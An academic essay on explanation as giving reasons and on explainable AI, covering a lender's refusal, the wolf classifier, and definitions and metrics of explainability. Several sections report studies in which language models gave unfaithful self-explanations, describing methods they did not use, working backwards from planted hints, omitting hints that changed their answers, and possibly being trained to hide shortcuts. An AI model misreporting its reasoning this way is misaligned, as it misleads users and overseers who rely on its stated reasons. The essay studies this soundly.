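In a draft paper, McHugh proposes that R is a reason why P happened if "P because R" is true, and divides the meaning of "because" into three parts.

The first is *sufficiency*, meaning R is enough for the outcome. Alice was born in Ireland and has an Irish passport. It sounds right to say she got the passport because she was born in Ireland, but wrong to say she got it because she was born in Europe, even though being born outside Europe would have prevented it. Similarly, the lender refused the applicant because she had missed two payments, not because she had missed at least one, since at her income one missed payment would not have been enough for a refusal. As with minimal sufficient reasons, whether R is enough depends on which cases we consider.

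The second part is *difference-making*. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, and the train reaches the station. Her flipping the switch is not a reason the train arrived, because it would have arrived on either track.

The third part is *production*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, but the bottle broke because of her throw, not his. McHugh says that Suzy's throw, unlike Billy's, is connected to the breaking by a chain of events, each of which would not have happened when it did without the one before it.

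Production also matters if the lender refuses anyone who has ever been bankrupt, and the applicant has been. If the lender's program checks for bankruptcy first and stops if it finds one, the bankruptcy is the reason for the refusal and the missed payments are like Billy's rock. If the program runs both checks before refusing her, the bankruptcy and the missed payments are both reasons. We can't tell from the lender's policy alone which of these happened.

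McHugh adds that talk of reasons sometimes also implies a belief. Samara finds no croissants at a bakery and orders a muffin, not knowing that the baker was too sick to bake. The baker's sickness caused her to order the muffin, but it wasn't *her* reason. McHugh finds "The reason Samara ordered a muffin was that the baker was sick" only partly acceptable, and concludes that the belief is an optional part of the meaning. These judgments are McHugh's own rather than survey results, but they suggest that ordinary speakers don't always distinguish reasons why from agents' reasons, which is a good argument for defining the two separately. McHugh also notes that a universe without intelligent life would contain no beliefs but would still contain reasons why its stars exploded, and the definition needs reasons in this sense.

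### The requirements

A reason must be a reason for a definite outcome that happened. "Why did the lender approve her?" has no answer, because the lender refused her. The outcome should also include a contrast. Pincock reports that Skow would accept contrasts for both the cause and the effect if causation turned out to need them. In the loan case, missing two payments rather than one is a reason why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her. Missing two rather than three is not a reason for this, because a third missed payment would have lowered her score to −1 and the lender would still have refused her.

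The contrast also shows what is wrong with the empty reason in the photocopier study. Having to make copies would explain why someone asks to use the machine rather than walking past it, but not why they ask to go first rather than wait. "Because I'm in a rush" would explain that, if it were true. But the experimenters asked because they were running an experiment, so neither remark was the real reason.

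Requiring a reason to be true rules out the wind that never blew and the burst tyre on a car whose four tyres were intact. The bank's letter about the applicant's address meets this requirement if she really did move there recently, but it still fails because the address is irrelevant.

Relevance is harder to state. David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causes. Skow tests this with an example in which he breaks a window with a baseball bat. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" gives information about the causes, since it rules out ghosts, but it seems false. It fails Woodward's test, because the window would have broken even if there had been ghosts.

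However, Skow also describes a case in which Woodward's test seems too strict. Suppose someone breaks a window with a bat while his confederates wait to break it in exactly the same way if he fails. The window broke because he hit it, although it would have broken even if he had been stopped. Interventionists can treat this case as they treat the bankruptcy, by asking what would have happened without the backup. By this test, the bat is relevant, while John Jones's birth-control pills and the applicant's years at her address are not.

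A reason must also lead to its outcome, not the other way round. The length of a flagpole's shadow is a good reason to *believe* the pole is 10 metres high, as *Preliminaries* points out, but it isn't a reason why the pole has that height. The definition uses "because" only for causes and grounds, which run from the reason to the outcome.

The last requirement is only that the explanans be *a* reason for the outcome, not every reason. A complete list would be endless. The causes of a bomb going off include someone lighting the fuse, the fuse burning, the oxygen in the room and everything that led the person to light the fuse. The applicant's income and her missed payments are each partial reasons for the refusal, and either can explain it to someone with the right contrast in mind.

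A vague answer differs from a partial one. If you ask who came to a party, "Alice" is part of the complete answer, while "some people from Massachusetts" rules out some possibilities but doesn't identify anyone. "Something in your file" is equally vague as an answer to the applicant, because it gives the location of the reason but not the reason itself. American credit law similarly rejects the statement that an applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards.

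The table applies the requirements to the main examples.

| Outcome | Proposed reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow is 10 metres long | The pole is 10 metres high | A reason |
| The pole is 10 metres high | The shadow is 10 metres long | Fails on direction |
| John Jones does not become pregnant | He takes birth-control pills | Fails on relevance |
| Someone asks to go first at the photocopier rather than wait | They have to make copies | Does not address the contrast |
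| The lender refuses the applicant rather than approving her | She missed two payments rather than one | A reason |
| The lender refuses the applicant | She has not lived at her address for long | Fails on relevance |
| The lender refuses the applicant | A bankruptcy that never happened | Fails on truth |

### Do people treat explanation as one-directional?

*Metaphysical Explanation*, a study of 867 people in the United States, casts some doubt on the requirement of direction. It used three pairs of facts that philosophers usually connect in only one direction. In the first pair, Fred is stressed, and he has high levels of the hormone cortisol. In the second, the rapper Eminem exists, and so does the set containing only him. In the third, eating snails is good, and God approves of it.

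Each participant read one story in which a character called Maria makes a "because" statement, and rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that it was true or false. The stories also mentioned a way of changing one of the two facts. Fred, for example, could take a drug that blocks cortisol or learn to meditate to relieve his stress. These are the shares of people who leaned towards "true":

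| Statement | Story about changing the fact after "because" | Story about changing the other fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fred is stressed because he has high cortisol | 71.6% | 65.3% |
| Fred has high cortisol because he is stressed | 77.5% | 54.3% |
| The set exists because Eminem exists | 85.7% | 57.6% |
| Eminem exists because the set exists | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Eating snails is good because God approves of it | 65.8% | 24.0% |
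| God approves of eating snails because it is good | 67.5% | 41.7% |

Most philosophers would say that the set exists because Eminem does, and would deny that Eminem exists because the set does. But most participants accepted whichever statement they read. In the stories about God, the proposed change significantly affected the ratings. When a prayer group was trying to change God's mind, for instance, people were more willing to say that eating snails is good because God approves of it.

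Each person saw only one statement, so some participants might accept only one direction and others only the opposite one. The researchers think this unlikely because agreement was so high in both directions. They also cite unpublished work in which the same people judged both directions and accepted both.

However, the stories may have encouraged these answers. Participants read that having stress and having high cortisol are the same thing, and some read that erasing the set would erase Eminem too. If changing either fact would change the other, someone who judges explanations by what makes a difference should accept both statements. Other participants may have taken "because" to introduce evidence, a possibility the researchers take seriously.

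The study also did not test simple causal cases such as the flagpole, but the researchers cite earlier work by Steven Sloman suggesting that people do treat causal explanations as running one way. The requirement of direction therefore seems secure for causes. For grounds, it may reflect philosophers' judgments more than everyday ones, and a working definition that includes it departs from ordinary usage in those cases.

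### What the definition leaves out

A definition limited to outcomes seems to exclude explanations of how zippers work, what words mean and why theorems hold, but it can easily cover some of them.

To explain how a zipper works, we can give reasons for a series of outcomes. The slider pushes the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so each tooth fits between two teeth on the other side. Because the teeth fit together this way, the rows hold when someone tries to pull them apart. We can also treat the zipper's ability to close as a state, and the shape and arrangement of its parts as its grounds. These two kinds of reasons cover much of what the new mechanists mean by explanation. They don't cover instructions, which aren't reasons why anything happened.

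Explanations of what a word means are harder to include. We can give reasons why zoologists stopped applying "fish" to whales, but someone who asks what "fish" means wants a definition. It seems better to leave these cases out.

The definition covers only some general facts. Pincock objects that Skow's restriction to events leaves out the question of why all whales are mammals, which no philosopher of science can dismiss as irrelevant. The definition can handle this question, since outcomes include states, and whales are mammals because they descended from earlier mammals. It doesn't cover theorems, because they have no such history. We could include them by replacing "came about" with "holds" and relying on grounds alone. But then nobody could test a proposed reason by changing it, since we can't make 3 divide 23 and check whether the strawberries can then be shared equally.

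Explanations that cite a purpose also need to be restated in terms of causes. "Smith's heart beats in order to circulate her blood" mentions an effect of the beating, not a cause. Skow considers the proposal that this sentence means that her ancestors' hearts circulated blood and that this is a cause of her having a heart that does so. He thinks this version is too simple and notes that philosophers disagree about whether any version can succeed. If none can, the definition will have to leave purposes out or treat them separately.

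The most serious cost is that the definition relies on the word "because" without saying what it means. Finlay's account of reasons can't fill this gap. If a reason is an explanation why, then defining an explanation as a reason takes us in a circle. There are several other options:

- Skow's theory replaces "because of R" with "R is a cause or a ground". This is short and covers the clear cases, but it needs an account of causes and grounds.
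- Benjamin Schnieder, whose view *Preliminaries* describes, says that a "because" statement is true when some relation of priority holds between the two facts. Causation and grounding are examples, and there may be others. This is more flexible but less exact.
- McHugh's three parts give more detailed guidance, especially about backups such as Billy's rock, though they rest largely on judgments about English sentences.
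- Woodward's interventionism offers a test that people can carry out, but it already uses the idea of causing a change.

A working definition can leave "because" undefined and use these accounts to decide disputed cases. If a lender's program refuses a loan, someone with access to the program can change one entry in the applicant's file, rerun the program and see whether the decision changes. This test can mislead when another factor would have led to the same decision, but it is enough to show that this applicant was refused because of her missed payments and not her years at the address.

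## When an AI system gives reasons, are they the reasons for its output?

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed the surrogate method LIME, used it on a neural network that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. They found that the network relied on snow, because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and most huskies did not. If this network labels a husky in a snowy garden "wolf", the snow is a reason why. The snow doesn't justify the label, since huskies go out in snow too. It is harder to say whether the snow is also the network's own reason, the way wanting fresh air was Elizabeth's reason for opening the window.

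### Explaining machines as we explain people

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that we can explain a network's decisions as we explain people's, by beliefs and desires. If a council bans tall buildings, we would learn more from hearing that the councillors wanted to protect nearby parks and believed the ban would do so than from scanning their brains during the vote. Zerilli thinks machines doing an official's job should normally meet the same standard as the official. Brains and deep networks are also both too intricate for anyone to follow step by step.

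Zerilli also argues for this standard without comparing machines to people. He thinks that to judge whether a decision was justified, we often need only a brief explanation that lets us predict what the system will do with other inputs. Explanations in terms of beliefs and desires can meet both requirements. Daniel Dennett calls this approach the "intentional stance". We predict a chess computer's next move by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules, which is much easier than tracing the current through its circuits. Zerilli claims only that treating machines as if they had beliefs helps us predict and interpret their behaviour, not that they literally have them. In the wolf case, the network "believed" that snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a bad reason.

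The weak point is the reliance on prediction. Zerilli mentions a real tool that uses 137 variables to estimate whether offenders will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that they could predict its results from only two, age and number of previous convictions. The tool might rely mainly on these two facts, or they might only be correlated with what it does rely on. Zerilli also imagines a tool that has no information about race but uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. He says that an account citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately.

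By this standard, even the bank's letter about the applicant's address could be valuable. Suppose that 50 of the lender's 100 applicants have moved recently, and that it refuses 45 of them but only 5 of the others. "The lender refuses people who have moved recently" is then right about 90 of the 100 decisions, although the scoring rule gives the address no weight. Changing only the address in an applicant's file would not change the decision, which shows that the address was not the reason for it. Zerilli's standard therefore needs to require correct predictions about altered files as well as about actual applicants. Some of the methods he discusses already vary one input at a time.

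The comparison with officials is also imperfect, because a councillor who gives a reason in public has some incentive to vote consistently with it later, whereas a simplified model fitted to a network's past outputs has no effect on what the network does next.

Zerilli accepts that we sometimes need to know more. One medical system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Their asthma could be the real reason for the system's prediction, but a doctor who knew only this could not tell whether to act on the prediction.

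### Reasons for a human overseer

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) want AI systems to give reasons so that a person can be responsible for acting on their recommendations. In their example, Herbert hires managers with the help of a program that ranks applicants. The program ranks April, a Black woman, too low because of her race and gender. If the program made the final decision and nobody could have foreseen the bias, there might be nobody for April to blame. Baum and colleagues therefore think a person like Herbert should usually decide.

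But Herbert also has to be able to know what he is doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour is not to blame if she could not have foreseen it. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but without the program's reasons he may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. If he learned that the program relied on her postcode and her college, he might recognise that the neighbourhood is mainly Black and the college historically Black, and suspect discrimination.

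The program's reasons matter most when Herbert disagrees with its choices. Suppose he puts April among his top three because of her grades, languages and experience abroad, but the program does not. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Unless Herbert can find out which, his choice will be arbitrary. If he followed the program only when its choices matched his, he might as well not use it.

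Baum and colleagues prefer reasons to counterfactual explanations because reasons show how each fact counted. Suppose the program has information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the program would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the bribe counted against April herself or merely cancelled the credit for her degree.

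They use "a program's reasons" to mean information that played a certain role in producing its recommendation, whether or not the program is aware of anything. This is close to what we have called reasons why. The two differ if April's file wrongly states that she has no work experience. That information can be one of the program's reasons for ranking her low, but it can't be a reason why the program did so, because it is false. The reason why can be the error in her file.

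Baum and colleagues say that explanations should cite information that contributed to the recommendation. But they also accept approximations, such as a simpler system that makes roughly the same recommendations for similar applicants. The simpler system might use work experience to reproduce rankings that the program based on postcodes. Herbert would see a respectable reason, follow the recommendation and still not know that he was discriminating. This could be worse than having no explanation, since without one he might have remained suspicious.

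### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals. He considers two families of theories about explaining a decision by someone's reasons. In the first, reasons are causal states or dispositions of the person who decides. But deciding for a reason also involves taking something to count in favour of the decision, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. In the second, giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a positive light from that person's perspective. The explainer must be able to say why the decision seemed good and must assume that the person has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions.

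The wolf classifier illustrates the second argument. If Herbert says he chose a candidate for her languages, we can ask why languages matter, and he can tell us about the company's customers abroad. But if we ask why snow counts in favour of "wolf", we can only point to the training pictures, which caused the network to respond to snow but don't show what was good about doing so from the network's perspective.

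Baum and colleagues could reply that they never meant "reason" in such a demanding sense, and Zerilli could reply that the intentional stance requires only successful predictions. The dispute is then partly about whether a system's reasons have to be reasons in Malle's sense or can be mere causes. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) uses "reason" in another sense. Its method calculates how strongly each neuron supports a proposition, such as that a picture shows the digit 2. A neuron's activity can be evidence for this proposition even if the network has no perspective, so the method doesn't answer Graff's objection.

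If an explanation is a reason for an outcome, we don't have to settle whether machines have reasons of their own. Graff himself suggests treating the outputs of XAI methods as causal explanations, and a correct causal explanation gives a reason why the outcome occurred. But as he warns, people who hear that a system "had its reasons" may still expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily.

### Reasons that language models state

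Unlike the wolf classifier, a language model can state reasons in words and answer questions about them. Researchers call these statements self-explanations. A self-explanation is faithful if it cites what produced the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. One task was to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model used two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95.

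When asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found an unfamiliar method in three mid-sized language models. These models represent numbers as a helix, a kind of spiral, and appear to add two numbers by manipulating their helices.

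As an explanation, the school method is brief and correctly predicts 95, so it does well on Zerilli's two standards, but the model didn't use that method to get the answer.

In other cases, the internal steps were the ones we would expect. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A self-explanation that mentioned Texas would therefore have given a real reason for the answer. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described a calculation that they found no evidence it had done. When they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead to it.

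The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so finding no evidence of a calculation does not prove that there was none. People also need several hours to make sense of the results, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Testing with planted hints

A cheaper test is to plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used multiple-choice questions, including one about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The test has three steps:

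1. Ask the question without a hint. The model correctly chooses the Mississippian culture.
2. Ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is the Hohokam culture. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to this answer.
3. Have a second model judge whether the first one's written reasoning acknowledges that the professor's opinion influenced it. Merely repeating the hint is not enough.

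Chua and Evans compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length in writing before answering. When a hint giving a professor's opinion changed its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged this 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary DeepSeek model. When a user instead responded to the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?", hardly any model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer. A few of the switches may have happened by chance, since models changed their answers 1 to 5 per cent of the time without any hint.

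In another study from 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Young ran a similar test on 12 models and obtained rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Results for a single model also vary widely, as these figures for DeepSeek-R1 show:

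| Study | Hint | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | A long argument for one option | 34% |
| Chua and Evans | A black square beside one option | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds | 39% |
| Young | Five kinds, more explicit than Chen's | 74.8% |

The result also depends on the judge. With Young's main judge, the 12 models were counted as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 switched answers. A second procedure, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three models, gave 82.6 per cent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. A single percentage from such a test is therefore not a reliable measure of how faithful a model is.

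Whether readers learn about the hint also depends on which part of the text they read. Searching by keywords alone, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Even the reasoning may not fully show how a model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research in which models settled on an answer early and kept producing reasoning afterwards.

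### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot mention everything that influenced an answer. When they repeated the test on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts failed it. Replacing the failed texts with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, so the texts had influenced those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

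They also generated many reasoning texts for the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts would mention it was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. With black squares or hidden labels as hints, generating more texts made little difference. This suggests that some omissions are random and others are systematic. But a user normally sees only one text, and if it omits the hint, it is incomplete even if another text might have mentioned it.

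An explanation need only give *a* reason, so reasoning that leaves out the hint is not necessarily false. But the question here is why the model chose Hohokam rather than Mississippian, and the hint made that difference. One model that didn't mention the professor wrote that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders. That claim is false, so it cannot be a reason for the model's answer. But writing it may still have been a step between the hint and the answer, just as a man's mistaken belief about rain can explain why he took his umbrella. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that hints affected answers through reasoning that never mentioned them.

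*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers the existing tests unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because a model can respond differently each time. It also notes that asking a model to explain its decision may change how it decides. The explanation might then be of a different decision from the one we were interested in.

Another test is whether self-explanations help predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models made these predictions with and without the explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore contain useful information about how models decide. But an explanation can help with prediction without giving the real reason, as with the applicant's address.

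### How training affects stated reasons

Training could make self-explanations less faithful. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them.

Chua and Evans found signs that ordinary training could have a similar effect. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses to the same question, where only one response acknowledged the hint. GPT-4o generally scored the other response higher. Developers often use such scores in training, although Chua and Evans did not have access to the scoring models that developers had used.

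Zerilli assumed that the systems he was discussing were too simple to have deceptive motives, which is reasonable for a network that sorts photographs. But a language model's stated reasons can become misleading even without a deceptive motive, if its training favours text that leaves out the real reasons.

### False accounts and useful simplifications

If an explanation is a reason for an outcome, the model's account of carrying the 1 is only an attempted explanation, because the model did not write 95 for that reason. The account still justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that 36 + 59 = 95. Often a justification is enough. For example, someone checking a restaurant bill doesn't need to know how the model added it up. But Herbert needs to know how the program ranked April, because a good justification for rejecting her would not show whether the program had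 discriminated.

Some philosophers think that requiring explanations of AI to be true is too strict. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the field should start from what it means to understand a model. In his view, any simplified model of a complex system is strictly false, but it can still help people understand that system. He compares this to explaining a bridge's collapse with Newtonian physics, even though relativity is more accurate. Zerilli likewise accepts highly idealised explanations if they predict reliably. Baum and colleagues point out that the reasons people give for their own acts are often approximations too.

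In the bridge example, we can still require the reason to be true while allowing an approximate description of how it led to the outcome. If a bridge collapsed because a lorry was too heavy for it, the lorry's weight is a true reason. Newton's equations describe how the weight led to the collapse, and their error is far too small to matter.

Simplified accounts of AI systems can be acceptable in the same way. "The lender refused you because of your missed payments" leaves out the applicant's income, and a surrogate model might put the penalty for each missed payment at 2.9 points instead of 3. Both still give a real reason, whereas citing her address gives a false one. The story about carrying the 1 is also false rather than simplified, because neither of the model's two paths carries anything. "It estimated the size of the sum and worked out the last digit" is just as short and, as far as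 the researchers could tell, true.

The drawback of this requirement is that some outputs of large networks may have no true explanation short enough for anyone to use. A false but simple model might then be the best way to predict what the network will do. People can reasonably use it, just as sailors navigate as if the stars moved around the earth. But it would be clearer to call it a predictive model than an explanation.

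True reasons can also mislead. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a lender whose system refuses an applicant because of a short employment contract. The system's historical data is biased, so it would otherwise have refused the same applicant for their ethnicity. The stated reason is true, but it suggests that a longer contract would be enough to get the loan. McDonnell recommends asking why the system refused the applicant *rather than accepting them*. The contract alone doesn't answer that question, so asking it may reveal the bias.

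## What makes a system explainable?

A system is explainable if people can get explanations of its outcomes, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Suppose that no applicant ever asks a lender why it refused a loan. The lender then never explains a refusal, but its scoring system may still be explainable, just as a bicycle that has never broken down may be repairable.

Some researchers use the word differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls explainability an "active characteristic" of a model, covering anything the model does to clarify its own workings. By that standard the lender's formula is not explainable, because it only adds up a score, even though a clerk can use it to explain any refusal in a minute. It seems better to use "explainable" like "repairable", which describes a bicycle that someone can repair, even though it can't repair itself.

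### What the ability depends on

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* holds that a system is explainable only in certain respects and to certain people. Similarly, whether something is repairable depends on the fault, the repairer, the tools and the price. A watchmaker can replace a worn spring when the watch's owner can't, and a phone with a glued case may cost more to repair than to replace.

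The formula and the applicant's file are enough to explain the refusal, but they do not explain the formula's weights, which came from past loans. If the lender has deleted its records of those loans, its refusals are still explainable, but the formula's weights are not.

The explainer can be the system itself, another program or a human expert, such as the engineer who writes the manual. Engineers call a system self-explainable if it produces its own explanations.

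A system can also lose its explainability. If the lender deletes applicants' files after a month, the missed payments are still the reason for the refusal a year later, but nobody can find that out. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, distinguish four levels of explainability, and record-keeping comes before any explaining:

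1. The system ignores the need for explanations.
2. It records the factors that may affect an outcome when the outcome occurs.
3. It explains single outcomes.
4. It explains how changes in the factors affect outcomes on average.

In their example, a hospital robot and a nurse compete for the same medical kit. To explain why the robot reached it first, someone may need to know where each of them started, how fast they moved and how much charge the robot had. Sensors have to record all this at the time.

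Explainability also has drawbacks. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and listed 57 qualities of a system that explainability may affect. Explanations can help developers find bugs and help people detect unfair decisions. But generating explanations requires extra components, reading them takes time, and they may reveal trade secrets or help people game the system.

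### Four definitions compared

Software engineers often treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, one that concerns a system's qualities, such as how easy it is to test, rather than the tasks it performs. Köhl and colleagues proposed a definition for this purpose in 2019, which *In Terms of Explainability* quotes alongside later ones. The table compares it with the definitions from Chazette and colleagues and from *In Terms of Explainability* itself, and with a criterion for machine-learning models from *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025).

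| Definition | What there has to be | What it explains | For whom | Does it have to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | A means that is able to produce an explanation | Some aspect of a phenomenon | A target group in a context | No separate clause |
| Chazette and colleagues | An explainer who enables understanding by giving information | An aspect of the system | An addressee in a context | No separate clause |
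| Merry and colleagues | An explanation | A model | An audience with a purpose | Yes, it must be accurate to the model |
| *In Terms of Explainability* | A system with the means to produce an explanation | Something about that system or another one | A target group with a goal, in a context | Not at first, but later it must be provably correct |

The biggest difference is between an explanation that exists and one that somebody can produce. For Merry and colleagues, a model is explainable if an accurate explanation of it exists, in language the audience can understand, that meets the audience's purpose. In their terms, it is *explained* only once someone has worked out the explanation and verified it. A model can therefore be explainable before anyone has explained it, which fits the idea of explainability as an ability.

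But requiring only that an explanation exist is a weak condition. Suppose someone could in principle write an accurate one-page account of a lender's neural network, but no known method would help anyone find it. The network is explainable under Merry and colleagues' definition but not under Köhl's, because no available means can produce the page. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, which Köhl co-wrote, states that the "mere theoretical existence" of an explanation is not enough. An explanation that nobody can find doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her. The condition would be even weaker if any reason for an outcome, in any form, counted as an explanation. Nearly every outcome has reasons, so nearly every system that had ever produced an output would be explainable.

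In practice, Merry and colleagues propose a test that someone can pass only by producing the explanation:

1. Represent the model as a network of simple operations and divide it into parts.
2. For each part, state what it does and give evidence that this is true, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the part.
3. Do the same for each way in which the parts combine.
4. Continue until the explanations cover the whole model, from inputs to outputs.

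For the loan rule, the parts are the points for income and the penalty for missed payments, and the evidence is the formula. The third step is to say that the lender combines the two and compares the total with the passing score. This step matters because knowing the parts doesn't tell us how they combine. If one part of a medical model calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure, the model might add the two risks or multiply them, with very different results.

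Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease. They argue that a model's type doesn't determine whether it passes, since a very large regression might fail where a neural network with few connections would pass. They do not claim that every model that fails is unexplainable. A model can also pass and still be wrong about the world, because the test only requires evidence of what the model does.

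Chazette and colleagues' definition has a different problem. It calls a system explainable if there is an explainer "who, by giving a corpus of information", enables the addressee to understand. Read literally, this requires someone to give an explanation, so a system that nobody had ever asked about would not qualify. They probably meant that the explainer *could* enable understanding by giving the information. Köhl's phrase "is able to produce" avoids the problem.

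*In Terms of Explainability* separates the system that explains from the system it explains. In its example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. An app on his phone later tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. He gets the explanation at a different time and place from the failed order. The paper presents this separation as a change from all earlier definitions, but the "means" in Köhl's definition could already be another system or a person.

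The paper is also unclear about which of the two systems is explainable. Its definition applies the word to the explaining system, here the app, but its list of requirements applies it to the system that needs explaining, here the coffee machine. The second usage is better, because "explainable" should work like "repairable", which describes the watch rather than the watchmaker. An app that can explain coffee machines is explanatory, and it makes the machines explainable.

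At the end, the paper adds that an explanation must consist of "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. The motive is sensible, because a false explanation can be dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, an ambulance driver relies on a traffic system's account of a junction he can't see, and a false account could get someone killed. But an explanation can be true without being provable. If engineers establish by careful experiments that a neural network refused an applicant because of her missed payments, they may be right even if they can't prove it from a verified model of the network. The paper also concedes that models of a system's surroundings are always simplified, and that provable correctness is not strictly necessary for explanations. It would be enough to require that an explanation be true, and to set the standard of evidence according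 to what is at stake.

### Measuring explainability

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, define explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". This is also an ability, but of information rather than of a system. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, justify the distinction on the grounds that people tailor an explanation to its recipient, whereas the same information can support both a short letter to an applicant and a technical report for an engineer.

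To measure this potential, Sovrano and Vitali draw on Achinstein's view that explaining means answering questions. Their program takes a text and a list of the things it should explain, which they call aspects. It then works as follows:

1. It splits the text into short statements.
2. It combines each aspect with general question words such as "why", "how" and "when", to give questions like "Why a refusal?"
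3. A language model scores how well each statement answers each question. The program ignores low scores and discards statements that repeat others.
4. It adds up the remaining scores for each question.

If P(q, a) is the total for question word q and aspect a, the program averages over the aspects and then over the question words:

R(q) = sum of P(q, a) over all aspects ÷ number of aspects

average degree of explainability = sum of R(q) over all question words ÷ number of question words

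Here is an example with invented scores. Suppose the aspects are the refusal and the missed payments, and the question words are "why" and "how". If a letter scores 0.6 and 0.2 on the two "why" questions, and 0.3 and 0.1 on the two "how" questions, then R(why) is 0.4, R(how) is 0.2, and the average is 0.3.

In their example, the aspects concern heart disease. A sentence about having an article accepted by a journal scores 0. "Angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29 on average, with 0.57 for "why" and 0 for both "who" and "when".

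Sovrano and Vitali also compared a credit-approval program with a copy that lacked the output of its explanation method. The full version covered every aspect on their list, while the copy covered 43 per cent and got a lower score. They acknowledge that this is an easy test, since it compares some explanation with almost none. They therefore also used data from user studies to check whether people did better on quizzes about a system when the information about it scored higher. They report statistically significant support for the measure.

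However, the program measures only how well the information addresses the questions, not whether it is correct. The bank's misleading letter answers a "why" question directly, so it would probably score about as well as a true one. Because the program adds up scores, a long document can also score higher than a short one that gives the applicant the reason she needs. The measure covers only information that someone has already written down, but a lender with no documentation could still find out why it refused someone by changing her file and running its system again.

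### Is every computer program explainable?

Each step a deterministic program takes follows from its input and the steps before it, and its developers can record them all. If such a record explains the output, every deterministic program is explainable, including a neural network with billions of weights. Randomness makes little difference, since the developers can record the random numbers too. Almost every program would then count as explainable, so a rule requiring AI systems to be explainable would require almost nothing of their developers.

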